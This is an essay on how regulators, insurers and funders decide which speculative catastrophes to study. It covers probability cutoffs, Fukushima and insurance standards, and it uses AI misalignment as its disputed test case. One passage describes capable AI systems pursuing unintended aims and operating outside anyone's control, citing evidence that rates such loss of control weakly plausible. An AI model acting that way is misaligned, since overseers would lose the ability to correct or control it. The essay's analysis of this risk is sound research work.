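# Which Speculative Catastrophes Deserve Research: Screening Rules and the Case of AI Misalignment

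## What a screening rule decides and how one can be tested

A screening rule is a general test for deciding which possible catastrophes get further attention. Regulators use such rules to leave trivial dangers out of their assessments. Insurers and governments use them to choose which disasters to plan for, and research funders use them, often without writing them down, to reject proposals. Judging whether a rule is good takes both risk analysis, which estimates how likely accidents and illnesses are, and philosophy, because many of the disputed catastrophes have never happened and nobody has statistics on them.

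Some screening rule is necessary because people can invent far more catastrophes than there are researchers and money to study. *Great Uncertainty About Small Things* (Hansson, 2005), a philosopher's paper on the feared dangers of nanotechnology, uses the term "mere possibility argument" for an argument that concludes what to do only from the fact that something could happen. For example, almost any action could set off a social conflict that ends in a war, so the mere possibility of war counts as much against opening a school as against opening a weapons laboratory. People can produce endless arguments of this kind.

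The problem would remain even with unlimited money. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, argues that the human mind cannot keep every uncertainty open at once. People therefore treat many uncertain beliefs as settled and reopen them when the stakes rise. In Hansson's example, a man checks a revolver, finds it empty and says he knows it is unloaded. If somebody then points it at his head and asks whether to pull the trigger, he can reasonably say no. Whether a person may set an uncertainty aside thus depends on the consequences of being wrong, and the decision to do so is provisional.

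### Hazard, probability and expected loss

The word "risk" has too many meanings to be very useful on its own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) lists five technical senses, including the unwanted event (lung cancer), its cause (smoking) and its probability (about a 50% chance that a smoking-related disease shortens a smoker's life). It is easier to use separate words. A hazard is a thing or process that could cause harm, such as an asteroid or a virus. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) uses "risk source" for nearly the same idea and reserves "catastrophic risk" for widespread harm on the scale of several million deaths or a severe disruption of the global order.

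The probability of a hazard is the chance, from 0 to 1, that it will do the harm in question within a stated period. Its annual frequency is the average number of times per year that it does that harm. For rare events, the annual probability and the annual frequency are nearly equal. An eruption that happens on average once in 10,000 years has a frequency of 0.0001 per year and a probability of about 0.0001 in any given year. For common events the two differ more, since only the frequency can exceed 1.

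Expected loss is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability, added up over the possible outcomes. Expected value is the same calculation with benefits counted as well as harms. Hansson compares a 1-in-1,000 chance of an event that kills 50 people with a 1-in-10 chance of an event that kills one. The expected losses are 0.05 deaths and 0.1 deaths, so by this measure the second event is twice as bad, even though it would kill far fewer people. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* applies the calculation to an experiment that might destroy the Earth, with a population of about 6 billion. At a probability of roughly 1 in 6 billion, the expected loss is already one death, and nobody would call the safety of an experiment likely to kill one person a negligible matter.

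This arithmetic needs a probability, and often nobody has one. Decision theorists use "risk" for decisions where the people deciding know the probabilities, and "uncertainty" for those where they don't, or know them only roughly. Strictly, only dice, fair coins and the like are clear cases of known probabilities. Hansson adds a worse condition, "great uncertainty", in which people may not know what their options are, what could follow from each, or which experts to trust. Self-replicating nanomachines were an example when Hansson wrote, because nobody knew whether they were feasible or what they would look like.

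Even a precise figure from a competent expert can mislead. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) points out that an expert's calculation gives the probability of a catastrophe on the assumption that the argument behind it is sound. If physicists calculate a chance of one in a billion, but one in a thousand arguments of that sort contains a serious flaw, then a flaw is a million times more likely than the catastrophe is by their calculation. Their figure is then of little use to a decision-maker.

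### Studying a hazard, paying to reduce it, tolerating it

A newly reported hazard calls for three decisions: whether to study it, whether to pay to reduce it, and whether to tolerate it. Disputes over speculative catastrophes tend to confuse these decisions, but they are easy to distinguish in the case of asteroids. Astronomers can search for objects whose orbits cross the Earth's without anyone building a spacecraft to deflect one. A government that pays for both the search and the spacecraft must still tolerate the risk from objects the telescopes miss.

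*Against the De Minimis Principle* (Lundgren and Stefánsson 2020) distinguishes tolerating a hazard from ignoring it. A patient who accepts a drug with a high risk of side effects because the expected benefit is large enough has weighed the side effects and tolerates them. Somebody who applies a *de minimis* rule ignores any risk they consider small enough to leave out of a decision, and so excludes it from the analysis meant to inform that decision. If a screen wrongly removes a hazard this way, a later and more careful stage will not correct the mistake, because it covers only the hazards that passed the screen.

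Deciding to study a possible catastrophe is also different from deciding to pay to prevent it. *Dark Speculation* (2025), a paper on using imagined scenarios to assess AI risks, warns regulators not to conclude that the most restrictive regulation is right just because a war game ends with the end of the world. The exercise also has to consider how people would best respond. This is a good objection to costly action based only on a scenario, but a much weaker objection to funding a little research into whether the scenario could happen.

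A research screen is a screening rule that decides only whether a hazard should be studied. It can be more generous than a rule that triggers a ban or a billion-dollar programme, because a pass commits people to less. A hazard that fails the test for regulation may therefore still merit research. Overlooking this is a mistake, and assuming that a hazard worth studying also warrants a law is an equally common one.

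### False alarms and misses

A screen can pass a hazard that is not real (a false alarm, or type I error) or reject one that is (a miss, or type II error). Loosening the rule produces more false alarms and fewer misses, so somebody has to decide how many false alarms to accept to avoid one miss.

Scientists normally take more care to avoid accepting false effects than to avoid missing real ones. Whoever asserts a new effect has to prove it, and the usual standards of statistical significance keep some real effects out of textbooks along with spurious ones. Those standards suit textbooks, but some practical decisions need different ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an aircraft engine that may have a serious defect. Nearly everyone would rather delay a sound aircraft than fly a faulty one. It also describes a new chemical whose first toxicity tests are inconclusive.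 The results are too weak to enter the body of accepted science, so they will never reach a regulator if policy draws only on accepted science. Hansson proposes a second route from data to policy, still supervised by scientists but with a standard of proof suited to the decision.

A research screen has more reason than most screens to avoid misses, because a false alarm wastes only the money spent on a study, while a miss may lead to a catastrophe. This reason is weaker when the number of possible hazards is unlimited. A fund that receives 1,000 proposals and can pay for 20 studies must reject 980 of them, however much it wants to avoid misses. Each study of an imaginary hazard then takes the place of another that might have found a real one, so false alarms can also cause misses.

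The errors are also hard to count. A hazard that has not struck may still be real, just as a reactor that has run for forty years without an accident may have been unsafe all along. Nobody can therefore use the historical record to work out how often a rule for civilisation-scale disasters misses real hazards. People can instead test the rule on hazards about which there is already wide agreement.

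### The accepted hazards and AI misalignment

We can test a screening rule on six hazards, which we will call the accepted hazards: asteroid impact, supervolcanic eruption, severe pandemic, nuclear war, extreme climate change and major reactor accident. Their probabilities differ widely, and so do the grounds for believing in them. Ord and colleagues name a pandemic and an asteroid impact as events that could kill more than a billion people. A reactor accident would probably kill far fewer, but it belongs on the list because governments have long treated it as worth serious study. Anyone who proposes a rule that rejects several of the six needs to explain why. The same applies to a rule that accepts all six along with every other proposed hazard, because it doesn't screen anything out.

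The disputed case is AI misalignment risk, the risk that capable AI systems pursue aims their developers did not intend and cause large-scale harm. The most feared outcome is loss of control, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines as AI systems operating outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. Misalignment does not guarantee that outcome, since developers might keep a misaligned system in check by other means. Experts disagree sharply about how likely loss of control is, and some call it implausible, according to a summary of the report by ASIS International, an association of security professionals. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 experimental studies of systems available up to mid-2025 and rated loss of control "weakly plausible". The rating describes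 the strength and direction of the evidence, not the probability of loss of control, and Uuk and colleagues take it as a reason to look for better evidence.

### Conditions for a defensible rule

A defensible screening rule applies general criteria instead of naming hazards. "Study pandemics and ignore AI" is only a list of verdicts, and a rule that excludes "dangers from software" is effectively the same list. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one AI developer that does use general criteria. The developer considers only risks that meet four tests: the causal pathway to the outcome is identifiable, the outcome would be catastrophic, existing tools could not bring it about in that form, and it would be either immediate or impossible to remedy. The evaluation still marks the developer down for omitting several risks, including loss of control, without saying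 which test they fail. A rule's suitability also depends on its setting. The third test makes sense for a company assessing what its own product adds to the world's dangers, but as a general rule it would exclude nuclear war, because the tools for it have existed for decades.

The rule must also give the same answer however the hazard is described. Probability cutoffs, which dismiss any hazard whose probability is below a set number, easily fail this condition. The EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging*, a wiki entry on tiny chances of enormous outcomes, takes a catastrophe with a 1% chance per century and restates it as a much smaller chance per minute. If a century has probability *P* of catastrophe and is divided into *n* periods with equal chances, the probability in each period is 1 − (1 − *P*)^(1/*n*), which is very nearly *P*/*n* when *P* is small.

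| Period | Periods in a century | Probability in each period |
|---|---|---|
| Century | 1 | 1 in 100 |
| Year | 100 | about 1 in 10,000 |
| Day | 36,525 | about 1 in 3.6 million |
| Minute | about 52.6 million | about 1 in 5.2 billion |

The danger is the same in every row, but it passes a cutoff of one in a million when an analyst calculates its probability per year and fails when the analyst calculates it per day. A cutoff is therefore meaningful only if it states the period it covers.

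Stating the period fixes only this one fault, because an analyst can also divide a hazard in other ways. "Severe pandemic" can be split into influenza, coronaviruses and many other families of pathogen, each less probable than the whole. Lundgren and Stefánsson divide a hazard by population. If everyone in a town of 1,000 is exposed to a chemical that gives each person a one-in-a-million chance of death, the town faces about a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing anybody, and its council may reasonably think that too small to discuss. But if 10,000 such towns reason the same way, together they ignore a risk to ten million people, with ten expected deaths and only about a 1-in-22,000 chance that nobody dies.

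The natural repair is to apply the rule to the whole population over the whole future. But another condition is that people must be able to apply the rule with the information they have. A regulator applying the repaired rule would need to know which other chemicals will come into use over the coming decades and what they will do in combination, and Lundgren and Stefánsson conclude that no ordinary decision-maker can manage this. The two conditions conflict because people need more information to apply a rule that guards more completely against slicing.

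Observation does not always supply the missing knowledge. Hansson imagines 1,000 people exposed to a substance that raises their rate of lung cancer from 10% to 10.5%. The substance causes five extra cases, which no study of the group could distinguish from chance variation. By Hansson's rule of thumb, even sensitive studies can miss an added lifetime risk of 1 in 100 for the most common fatal diseases, but people usually propose limits of concern that are hundreds or thousands of times smaller. A screening rule that requires a measured effect will therefore miss many risks that its own users would consider serious.

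Finally, a rule needs a justification beyond the verdicts it gives. Hansson's treatment of the war example has one. If a possibility is equally credible whichever option people choose, it cannot favour any option, and they can leave it out. That reasoning holds whether or not anyone likes the result. By contrast, a rule that ignores every catastrophe without a precedent in human history would exclude full-scale nuclear war. Its defender can add an exception for weapons that already exist, but if the only ground for the exception is that it brings nuclear war back, the rule is again just a list of accepted hazards. Judgments about which hazards deserve research are evidence for or against a rule, but they can be wrong. If a well-justified rule rejects supervolcanic eruptions, someone has to find a flaw in the justification or argue that research on supervolcanoes is a waste of money.

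## Probability cutoffs used by safety regulators

Regulators have long used probability cutoffs, mostly to decide which cancer-causing chemicals to restrict and which accidents at nuclear sites to analyse. The best-known cutoff is one in a million. Officials chose it to answer a narrow question about drugs given to livestock, but people often quote it as the level at which any risk becomes negligible. Nuclear regulators set their own cutoffs separately, and those measure different things.

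### How one in a million became a standard

In 1958 the United States Congress declared that no food additive was safe if it caused cancer in people or animals. Rodricks (2019), who worked in a regulatory agency in the 1970s, recalls that federal authorities then regarded carcinogens as unsafe at any level of exposure. The authorities had no systematic way to deal with the growing number of carcinogens. In 1959 a weedkiller in cranberries caused a national scare just before Thanksgiving, and the government asked the National Cancer Institute which carcinogens were safe and at what dose.

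Mantel and Bryan (1961) argued in *"Safety" Testing of Carcinogenic Agents* that no experiment can show a dose to be perfectly safe. If 100 mice receive a chemical and none develops a tumour, the true risk could still be as high as 4.5% per mouse, because at that risk all 100 would remain tumour-free about one time in a hundred (0.955^100 ≈ 0.01). With 1,000 tumour-free mice, the upper limit falls to 0.46%. To show directly, with 99% assurance, that a risk is below 1 in 100 million, a laboratory would need about 460 million mice without a tumour. Experiments of a practical size can directly establish only risks of about 1 in 100 or more.

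Mantel and Bryan therefore chose a risk low enough to call "virtual safety", 1 in 100 million, and worked out the matching dose from experiments at much higher doses. For the 100 healthy mice the calculation runs as follows:

1. The highest risk consistent with the result is 4.5%. On the bell curve that statisticians use for such data, this lies 1.695 standard deviations below the mean.
2. A risk of 1 in 100 million lies 5.612 standard deviations below the mean, so the gap is 3.917.
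3. Mantel and Bryan assume that a tenfold cut in the dose lowers the risk by only one standard deviation. For most substances that scientists had measured, the drop was two or more.
4. The dose must therefore fall by a factor of 10^3.917, or about 8,300.

The same clean result would require a 190,000-fold cut if it came from only 10 mice, and an 1,800-fold cut if it came from 1,000. A company with little evidence gets a very low limit and can get a higher one by testing more animals. The caution comes mostly from the assumption in the third step, which nobody can check because it concerns doses at which almost no animal falls ill.

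Mantel and Bryan called their definition of virtual safety arbitrary and said that others could use a different one. When asked how he had picked the number, Mantel replied, "We just pulled it out of a hat," according to Kelly's *The Myth of 10⁻⁶ as a Definition of Acceptable Risk* (1991).

The figure of 1 in 100 million entered regulation because of a gap in the law on animal drugs. Farmers could give livestock a carcinogenic drug if an approved test found no residue of it in food from the animals. But a crude test can miss a residue, so the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had to decide how sensitive the test must be. In a 1973 proposal in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, the FDA adopted Mantel and Bryan's procedure and gave 1 in 100 million as an example of an acceptable lifetime risk. It described the resulting exposure limit as "arbitrary but conservative".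 Mantel and Bryan had assumed that risk falls slowly as the dose is reduced. The FDA weakened this safeguard by planning to estimate the rate from the experiments, using the cautious end of the statistical range.

The FDA's final rule of February 1977 raised the acceptable risk from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 1 million. Many commenters had called the earlier number too strict, and the head of the agency agreed that it restricted useful products without much benefit to health. When the FDA proposed the rule again in March 1979, it said the permitted risk must not significantly increase human cancer but should otherwise be as high as possible, so that companies could use the drugs and additives that Congress meant to allow. Outside suggestions had ranged from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 100 million. The agency said that it was hard to choose between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1 million, and that it took the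 more cautious number to protect health.

This history shows that one in a million is a compromise, but not that it is unreasonable. A regulator has to tell laboratories how sensitive a test should be, which requires some figure, and several may be equally defensible. The FDA's final rule of December 1987 reported a clear consensus among commenters that risks around 1 in 1 million were insignificant, with less agreement about higher ones. The commenters were considering added cancers from residues in food, in a society where cancer is already common, and had not been asked about disasters.

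Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Regulation of Carcinogenic Compounds Used in Food-Producing Animals* (1987), in the version current in August 2026, the FDA calculates the residue concentration that would give test animals a lifetime cancer risk of 1 in 1 million. It assumes that this concentration poses no significant risk to people. The company must then supply a test sensitive enough to enforce that limit, and anything below the test's limit of detection counts as "no residue". The FDA has explained that it can never conclude that no trace remains, so it needed a definition that a laboratory could apply.

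Other agencies adopted the number, but when Kelly asked agencies that used it where it came from, none could cite a source. One official thought it was the chance of being hit by lightning, and another had assumed people just liked the phrase. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rules from 1990 for cleaning up hazardous waste sites generally accept an added lifetime cancer risk between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1 million, and officials start from the stricter end. For pesticide residues, Turner (2011), a Washington lawyer, reads the Food Quality Protection Act of 1996 as allowing a cancer risk of no more than 1 in 1 million in both raw and processed food.

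### What agencies did with 132 cancer risks

*Cancer risk management* (Travis, Richter and colleagues, 1987) examined how agencies decide about particular chemicals, which their official cutoffs don't show. It reviewed 132 federal decisions in which the agency had an estimate of the cancer risk before it decided. For each decision, it recorded up to three measures: the lifetime risk to the most exposed person, the number of people exposed, and the number of extra cancers expected in that population. It used the agencies' estimates unadjusted because those were what officials had when they decided. The estimates were upper limits; for the sweetener saccharin, the FDA's was 1,200 cancer deaths a year, and the agency said the true number could be as low as zero.

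The agencies acted on every chemical with an individual lifetime risk above 4 in 1,000 and, except in one FDA decision, did nothing to reduce risks below 1 in 1 million. Travis and colleagues found that both levels varied with the expected number of cancers. When a hazard threatened few people, agencies always acted above about 4 in 1,000 and never below 1 in 10,000. When it threatened the whole country, those levels fell to about 3 in 10,000 and 1 in 1 million.

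The shift makes sense because the same individual risk causes more cancers in a larger population. A lifetime risk of 1 in 10,000 means one expected cancer in a town of 10,000 people, but 23,000 in the United States, whose population the study took to be 230 million. At 1 in 1 million, the national total is 230. Agencies were stricter about individual risk when more people faced it, though not by enough to keep the total constant. They would leave alone a hazard expected to cause 230 cancers across the country, but sometimes acted on one expected to cause two or three in a small town.

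Officials gave the low number of expected deaths as their main reason for not regulating a risk. For example, the EPA declined to regulate radioactive emissions from plants that make phosphorus, although it considered the risk to the most exposed people relatively high. It weighed that risk against the small number of expected deaths and other factors such as cost.

Among the 23 chemicals for which Travis and colleagues had cost figures, agencies regulated those between the two levels only if regulation cost less than $2 million per life saved. Above the upper level, they regulated regardless of cost. The cost data were limited, but the $2 million figure is close to the EPA's guidance at the time, $1.5 million. Sadowitz and Graham (1995), reviewing the study later, also observe that population size and the cost of control affected decisions about the smaller risks.

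Travis and colleagues were surprised at how consistent the agencies were, and proposed turning the pattern into explicit guidelines. Consistency helps companies know what to expect, but it cannot show that the levels are right. The levels also changed over time. Before 1980, officials generally treated 1 in 1 million as the lower level regardless of population size. The more lenient level for small populations comes entirely from decisions after 1983, most of them made under the Reagan administration. The sample also contains only chemicals whose risk somebody had already estimated, so it cannot show how many dangerous chemicals the agencies missed because nobody had studied them.

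### Screening events at Yucca Mountain

Yucca Mountain in Nevada is the proposed site of an underground store for nuclear waste. To get a licence, the US Department of Energy must predict how much radiation could reach people over the next 10,000 years and beyond. The list of things that might go wrong is endless, so the Code of Federal Regulations' *Limits on performance assessments* (2010) sets out what the prediction must cover.

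The department first estimates the annual chance of each event or process, such as a volcanic eruption through the store. If the chance is below 1 in 100 million, the department must leave the event out of the official assessment, even if an engineer is worried about it. The department may omit a more likely event if including it would not significantly change the results for the first 10,000 years.

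Two narrower assessments, which cover groundwater and people accidentally drilling into the store, have a looser cutoff. The department must exclude from them any event with an annual chance below 1 in 100,000. For the period after 10,000 years, the department keeps the events it has already included and must also consider earthquakes, volcanic activity, climate change and corrosion. It may simplify these, for instance by representing climate change as a steady increase in the water flowing through the rock.

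These annual chances add up because the store must last so long. An event with an annual chance of 1 in 100 million has a 1-in-10,000 chance of happening within 10,000 years, and about a 1% chance within a million. At 1 in 100,000 per year, the chance over 10,000 years is about 9.5%, so the groundwater assessment can omit an event that is nearly that likely to happen during the period it covers.

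The first test takes little work, but it doesn't account for an event's consequences. The second requires at least a rough idea of those consequences, so the department must do some of the analysis that screening is supposed to save. Ignoring consequences is fairly safe at Yucca Mountain because the worst outcome is a release of radiation from one site. A meteorite big enough to dig up the waste would do far more damage by its impact than by spreading the radiation.

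### Screening hazards at nuclear reactors

Reactor operators face a similar problem with external hazards, which are dangers from outside the plant such as floods, storms and aircraft crashes. The Nuclear Energy Agency's *Examination of Approaches for Screening External Hazards for Nuclear Power Plants* (2019) surveyed how regulators and engineers decide which of them need detailed analysis. American plants mostly follow a 2013 standard from two engineering societies, along with guidance from the industry's research institute. The process has four stages:

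1. Analysts list every hazard that might affect the site. The institute's guidance names 68.
2. They remove hazards that cannot reach the plant, that develop slowly enough for staff to respond, or that another hazard on the list already covers. An inland plant can drop tsunamis at this stage.
3. They make a deliberately pessimistic calculation for the others. A hazard drops out if it would damage the reactor core less than once in a million years. It also drops out if the event that the plant was designed to survive happens less than once in 100,000 years and would even then damage the core less than one time in ten.
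4. They walk around the plant and its surroundings to check that the reasons for each exclusion hold.

The two tests in the third stage set the same cutoff, since 1 in 100,000 multiplied by 1 in 10 is 1 in a million. The societies were already revising and expanding this part of the standard when the Nuclear Energy Agency published its survey.

Other countries use very different cutoffs. Some cutoffs determine which events a plant must withstand, and others determine what analysts may leave out of a risk calculation.

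| Country or body | What the number measures | Annual frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Western European regulators | Natural event the plant must withstand | 1 in 10,000 or rarer |
| Germany | Flood the plant must withstand | 1 in 10,000 |
| Germany | Earthquake the plant must withstand | 1 in 100,000 |
| Russia | Human-made event used in the design | 1 in 1 million |
| United States (2013 standard) | Core damage small enough to omit | below 1 in 1 million |
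| Canada (existing reactors) | Large release of radiation small enough to omit | below 1 in 10 million |
| Switzerland | Core or fuel damage small enough to omit | below 1 in 1 billion |

A country can reasonably set different cutoff frequencies for floods that exceed a plant's design, core damage, and large releases of radiation, because one doesn't always lead to the next. But the American and Swiss cutoffs both concern core damage, and they differ by a factor of 1,000. The Nuclear Energy Agency found that many of the documents give no reasons for their numbers, so a reader cannot tell whether the Swiss have a better argument or just a stronger preference for caution. Some methods also set the cutoff as a percentage of a plant's existing risk, which allows a plant with a higher risk to ignore hazards that a safer plant would have to consider.

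The screening methods took almost no account of uncertainty. Most documents don't specify whether their cutoff applies to the mean, the median or an upper limit of the estimated frequency, though the choice can determine whether a hazard is screened out. The survey mentions a type of small coolant leak whose frequency analysts put between 1 in a million and 1 in 1,000 per year, with 90% confidence. If the uncertainty follows the usual lognormal curve, which has a long tail of high values, the median is about 1 in 32,000 and the mean about 1 in 3,500. A cutoff of 1 in 10,000 would therefore exclude the leak if applied to the median but not if applied to the mean. The American standard specifies means, while Finland and the German earthquake rule specify medians.

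Reactor studies also leave out armed conflict and pandemics, although both happen every few decades or centuries. The Nuclear Energy Agency suggests that, since the studies already omit these much likelier events, analysts could also drop events with frequencies around 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100 million per year. That would make the studies more consistent, but so would adding wars and pandemics. Both could matter to reactor safety, since a war can cut a plant's power supply and a pandemic can keep its operators at home. Their absence from these studies doesn't show how much they matter elsewhere. Severe pandemics and nuclear war are on the list of accepted hazards, and a reactor engineer can leave them out partly because other people are responsible for them.

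### What happened at Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9 earthquake cut the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan off from the electricity grid. A tsunami about 14 metres high then flooded its emergency generators, and three reactors melted down. The Nuclear Energy Agency attributes the accident directly to a combination of external hazards that far exceeded what the operator and the regulator had expected.

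The operator of Fukushima had included tsunamis in its analysis but prepared only for one of about 6 metres, despite evidence that this was too low. A large tsunami had struck the coast further north in 869. In 2008 the company's own engineers calculated that a wave might reach 15.7 metres at the site, based on a government body's view of where great earthquakes could occur. Managers asked for further study and did not build new defences in the meantime. The screening failure at Fukushima was therefore to consider tsunamis but exclude the most dangerous ones.

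A stricter cutoff would not have prevented this, because the mistake was in the estimate. An analyst who is convinced that waves at a site cannot exceed 6 metres will dismiss a 14-metre wave whether the cutoff is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in a billion. Smaller cutoffs also require more reliable estimates, because the argument behind an estimate may be flawed, as Ord and colleagues warn.

The accident also showed the danger of screening hazards one at a time. If two independent events each have a 1-in-1,000 chance in a given year, the chance of both is 1 in a million, which is low enough for many screening rules to exclude the combination. But if the first event causes the second, the chance of both may be close to 1 in 1,000. An earthquake, for example, can cut the power and cause the tsunami that floods the backup supply. The American industry's institute published new screening guidance in December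 2011, and its 2015 update includes a method for combined hazards.

An accident that exceeds a plant's design does not necessarily prove the screening wrong. If 200 sites each have a 1-in-10,000 annual chance of a flood worse than they can withstand, such a flood should occur somewhere about every 50 years. Regulators who set a limit for each site accept this total risk, even if they have not calculated it. The case against the Fukushima analysis rests on the warnings the company had before the tsunami.

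One proposed improvement is to use physics as well as statistics. Records of floods and storms are short, so analysts estimating the height of a once-in-10,000-years flood must extend a curve far beyond the data. The Nuclear Energy Agency points out that the atmosphere can hold only so much water, so there should be a maximum rate of rainfall that analysts could build into the curve. Such a limit would be a much better reason to ignore an event than a low estimated probability. But a wrong limit is worse than none, as the belief in a 6-metre maximum shows. Some hazards have no useful limit, because the worst case keeps growing as analysts consider rarer events. The survey quotes a European project that gives the tsunami from an asteroid impact as an example.

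### Why these numbers do not carry over to a threat to everyone

These cutoffs cover different periods, people and outcomes. A government would have to account for these differences before using one to decide which threats to humanity deserve attention.

| Rule | Cutoff | Period | Who or what it covers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA animal drugs | 1 in 1 million | Lifetime | One consumer, judged from test animals | Cancer |
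| EPA waste sites | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1 million | Lifetime | One person exposed to the site | Cancer |
| Yucca Mountain | 1 in 100 million | Year | One waste store | Any event that might affect the store |
| US reactor standard | 1 in 1 million | Year | One plant | Core damage |

The FDA and the American reactor standard both use a cutoff of one in a million, but the FDA's covers a lifetime and the reactor standard's covers a year. Over a life of 80 years, the reactor cutoff comes to about 1 in 12,500, which is 80 times more lenient than the FDA's. The Yucca Mountain cutoff of 1 in 100 million per year comes to about 1 in 1.25 million over the same period, nearly the same as the FDA's.

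Governments already take asteroid impacts seriously, but whether one counts as likely enough to consider depends on which of these cutoffs is applied, and none was meant for asteroids. The Nuclear Energy Agency uses a probability of 5 in 100 million per year for the impact of an object more than 5 kilometres wide, which could cause a mass extinction. That is one-twentieth of the reactor cutoff but above the Yucca Mountain cutoff. It is also above the FDA's cutoff, because the chance over an 80-year life is about 1 in 250,000.

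The number of people a single event could kill matters even more. If each of the world's 8 billion people had a separate 1-in-1-million lifetime risk of cancer from a chemical, very close to 8,000 of them would get cancer from it. If a single event had a 1-in-1-million chance of killing everyone within the same period, the expected number of deaths would be 8,000, but the actual number would be either zero or 8 billion. The cancer rules contain no guidance on this kind of risk, because a chemical residue doesn't kill a whole population at once. Some philosophers would also count the loss of all future generations, which would make the two cases differ even more.

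Applying the reactor cutoff to other catastrophes would also be inconsistent with how agencies have regulated chemicals, because they would routinely ignore dangers larger than ones they have acted on. Take an event with a 1-in-1-million annual chance of killing all 340 million people in the United States. Each person's lifetime risk is about 1 in 12,500. Travis and colleagues found that agencies left nationwide cancer risks unregulated below a lifetime risk of about 1 in 1 million, which is 80 times smaller. The expected loss from the event is 340 deaths a year. At $2 million per life saved, the cost that separated regulated from unregulated chemicals in the 1980s, removing the danger completely would be worth up to $680 million a year.

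The reactor and Yucca Mountain screens are also parts of larger systems. An engineer can leave a giant asteroid out of a study of one plant because astronomers still study the threat. When a screen covers all threats to humanity, no other group is responsible for the ones it drops. Regulators can correct ordinary cutoffs after a bad result, as the nuclear industry tried to do within nine months of Fukushima, but only if people and institutions survive to make the correction.

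Finally, these cutoffs work only when someone can estimate a probability to compare with them. Mantel and Bryan had results from mice at high doses, and reactor engineers have records of smaller floods and earthquakes. Both groups extrapolate far beyond their data, and Fukushima shows how badly this can fail even with centuries of evidence about the same coast. A new kind of catastrophe may have no smaller cases to extrapolate from. An analyst can still offer a probability, but it will rest on judgment and argument, so a difference between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million may reflect little more than who made the estimate.

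## How insurers and governments choose which disasters to plan for

Insurers and governments also prepare for disasters that have little or no history. Insurers must decide how much money to keep in reserve, and governments must decide what equipment to buy and which staff to train. Both use probability thresholds for part of this work and written scenarios for the rest. They pick disasters that help them make these decisions, so a hazard can be missing from their plans for reasons unrelated to whether it is real.

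### The 1-in-200-year standard

Solvency II, the European Union's law on insurers' finances, has applied since 2016. It requires an insurer to hold enough capital to have at least a 99.5% chance of covering its losses over the next year. An insurer that just meets the standard has a 1-in-200 chance of running out of capital in any one year, and about an 18% chance over 40 years. Britain kept the standard after it left the EU.

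A large insurer can use its own model. It might simulate 10,000 versions of the coming year, rank them from smallest loss to largest, and hold enough capital to cover the loss in the 9,950th. Other insurers use a standard formula that specifies the shocks they must withstand. A life insurer, for example, must be able to absorb a year in which an extra 1.5 of every 1,000 insured people die.

The severity of the 50 worst simulated years has no effect on the result. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 houses scattered around the country, each worth £200,000 and each with a 1-in-1,000 chance of burning down in a year. It should expect ten fires a year, costing £2 million in total, and in 199 years out of 200 it will have no more than 19 fires, costing £3.8 million. A second insurer covers 10,000 similar houses that all stand below one dam, which has a 1-in-1,000 annual chance of failing and destroying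 them all. Its expected annual loss is also £2 million. But the dam holds in 999 years out of 1,000, so the 99.5% standard requires no capital against a failure that would cost £2 billion.

Switzerland's rules deal with this better because they use the average loss in the worst 1% of years, which depends on the size of the disaster. The dam fails in a tenth of those years, so the second insurer would need £200 million, though that would still not be enough to pay the claims.

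If used to screen research topics, the 1-in-200 standard would exclude asteroid impacts and supervolcanic eruptions, which are far rarer. It leaves out events 5,000 times as frequent as the ones that American reactor analysts may leave out. The standard is still reasonable for deciding how much capital insurers must hold, because capital is expensive, customers pay for it through their premiums, and when an insurer fails, another company or a compensation fund can often take over its policies.

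Supervisors know the standard has gaps and use scenarios to fill some of them. Lloyd's of London, a market of competing insurance groups called syndicates, has prescribed disaster scenarios since the 1990s. Each syndicate estimates what it would pay if, for example, a two-tonne bomb exploded in Manhattan or two airliners collided over a city. Because every syndicate uses the same scenarios, Lloyd's can add up their estimates to find what the whole market would owe. It can also check whether too many syndicates rely on the same reinsurer, a company that insures insurers.

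British supervisors also require reverse stress tests, in which an insurer starts from its own failure and works backwards to the events that could cause it. The insurer with 10,000 houses below a dam would immediately identify the dam's failure as one of these events. Insurers can start this exercise without agreeing on a probability, so it is useful for hazards without statistics.

### What insurers cannot cover

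Insurers can comfortably cover a risk if they have many customers who rarely suffer losses at the same time. They also need a rough idea of how often losses happen and how large they get, and customers must not be able to cause or exaggerate losses easily. House fires meet these conditions fairly well. War does not, because it can destroy a whole country's property at once and past wars are a poor guide to when the next one will start. Insurers therefore exclude war from most ordinary policies.

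Sometimes a government wants an activity to continue even though insurers won't cover its worst accidents. In the 1950s American insurers would provide only $60 million of cover for a reactor accident, far less than the damage one might do. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, Congress promised up to $500 million more per accident and limited the industry's liability to the combined $560 million. If an accident costs more than the insurance covers, reactor owners now have to share the next layer of costs. Household policies generally still exclude nuclear accidents.

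Before the attacks of September 11, 2001, most American commercial insurance policies covered terrorism without a separate charge. The attacks cost insurers tens of billions of dollars, and reinsurers stopped offering terrorism cover. Congress responded in 2002 with the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, which requires insurers to offer the cover and commits the government to paying most of the cost of very large attacks. Britain had created a similar scheme in 1993, after IRA bombings in London. In both countries, insurers withdrew just after terrorism had proved more dangerous than they had assumed, so the new exclusions were not evidence that the danger was imaginary.

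### Costing a radiological bomb in Atlanta

The US Treasury, which runs the American scheme, asks insurers to estimate their losses from attacks that have never happened. *Dark Speculation* reprints one of these requests, in which a car bomb explodes at a named street corner in Atlanta at 11:00 a.m. on 19 September 2023. The bomb contains 100 pounds of TNT and 15,000 curies of caesium-137, a radioactive metal. The blast spreads the caesium over 200 metres, and a light wind from the southwest carries it about 10 kilometres further across a quarter-circle of the city.

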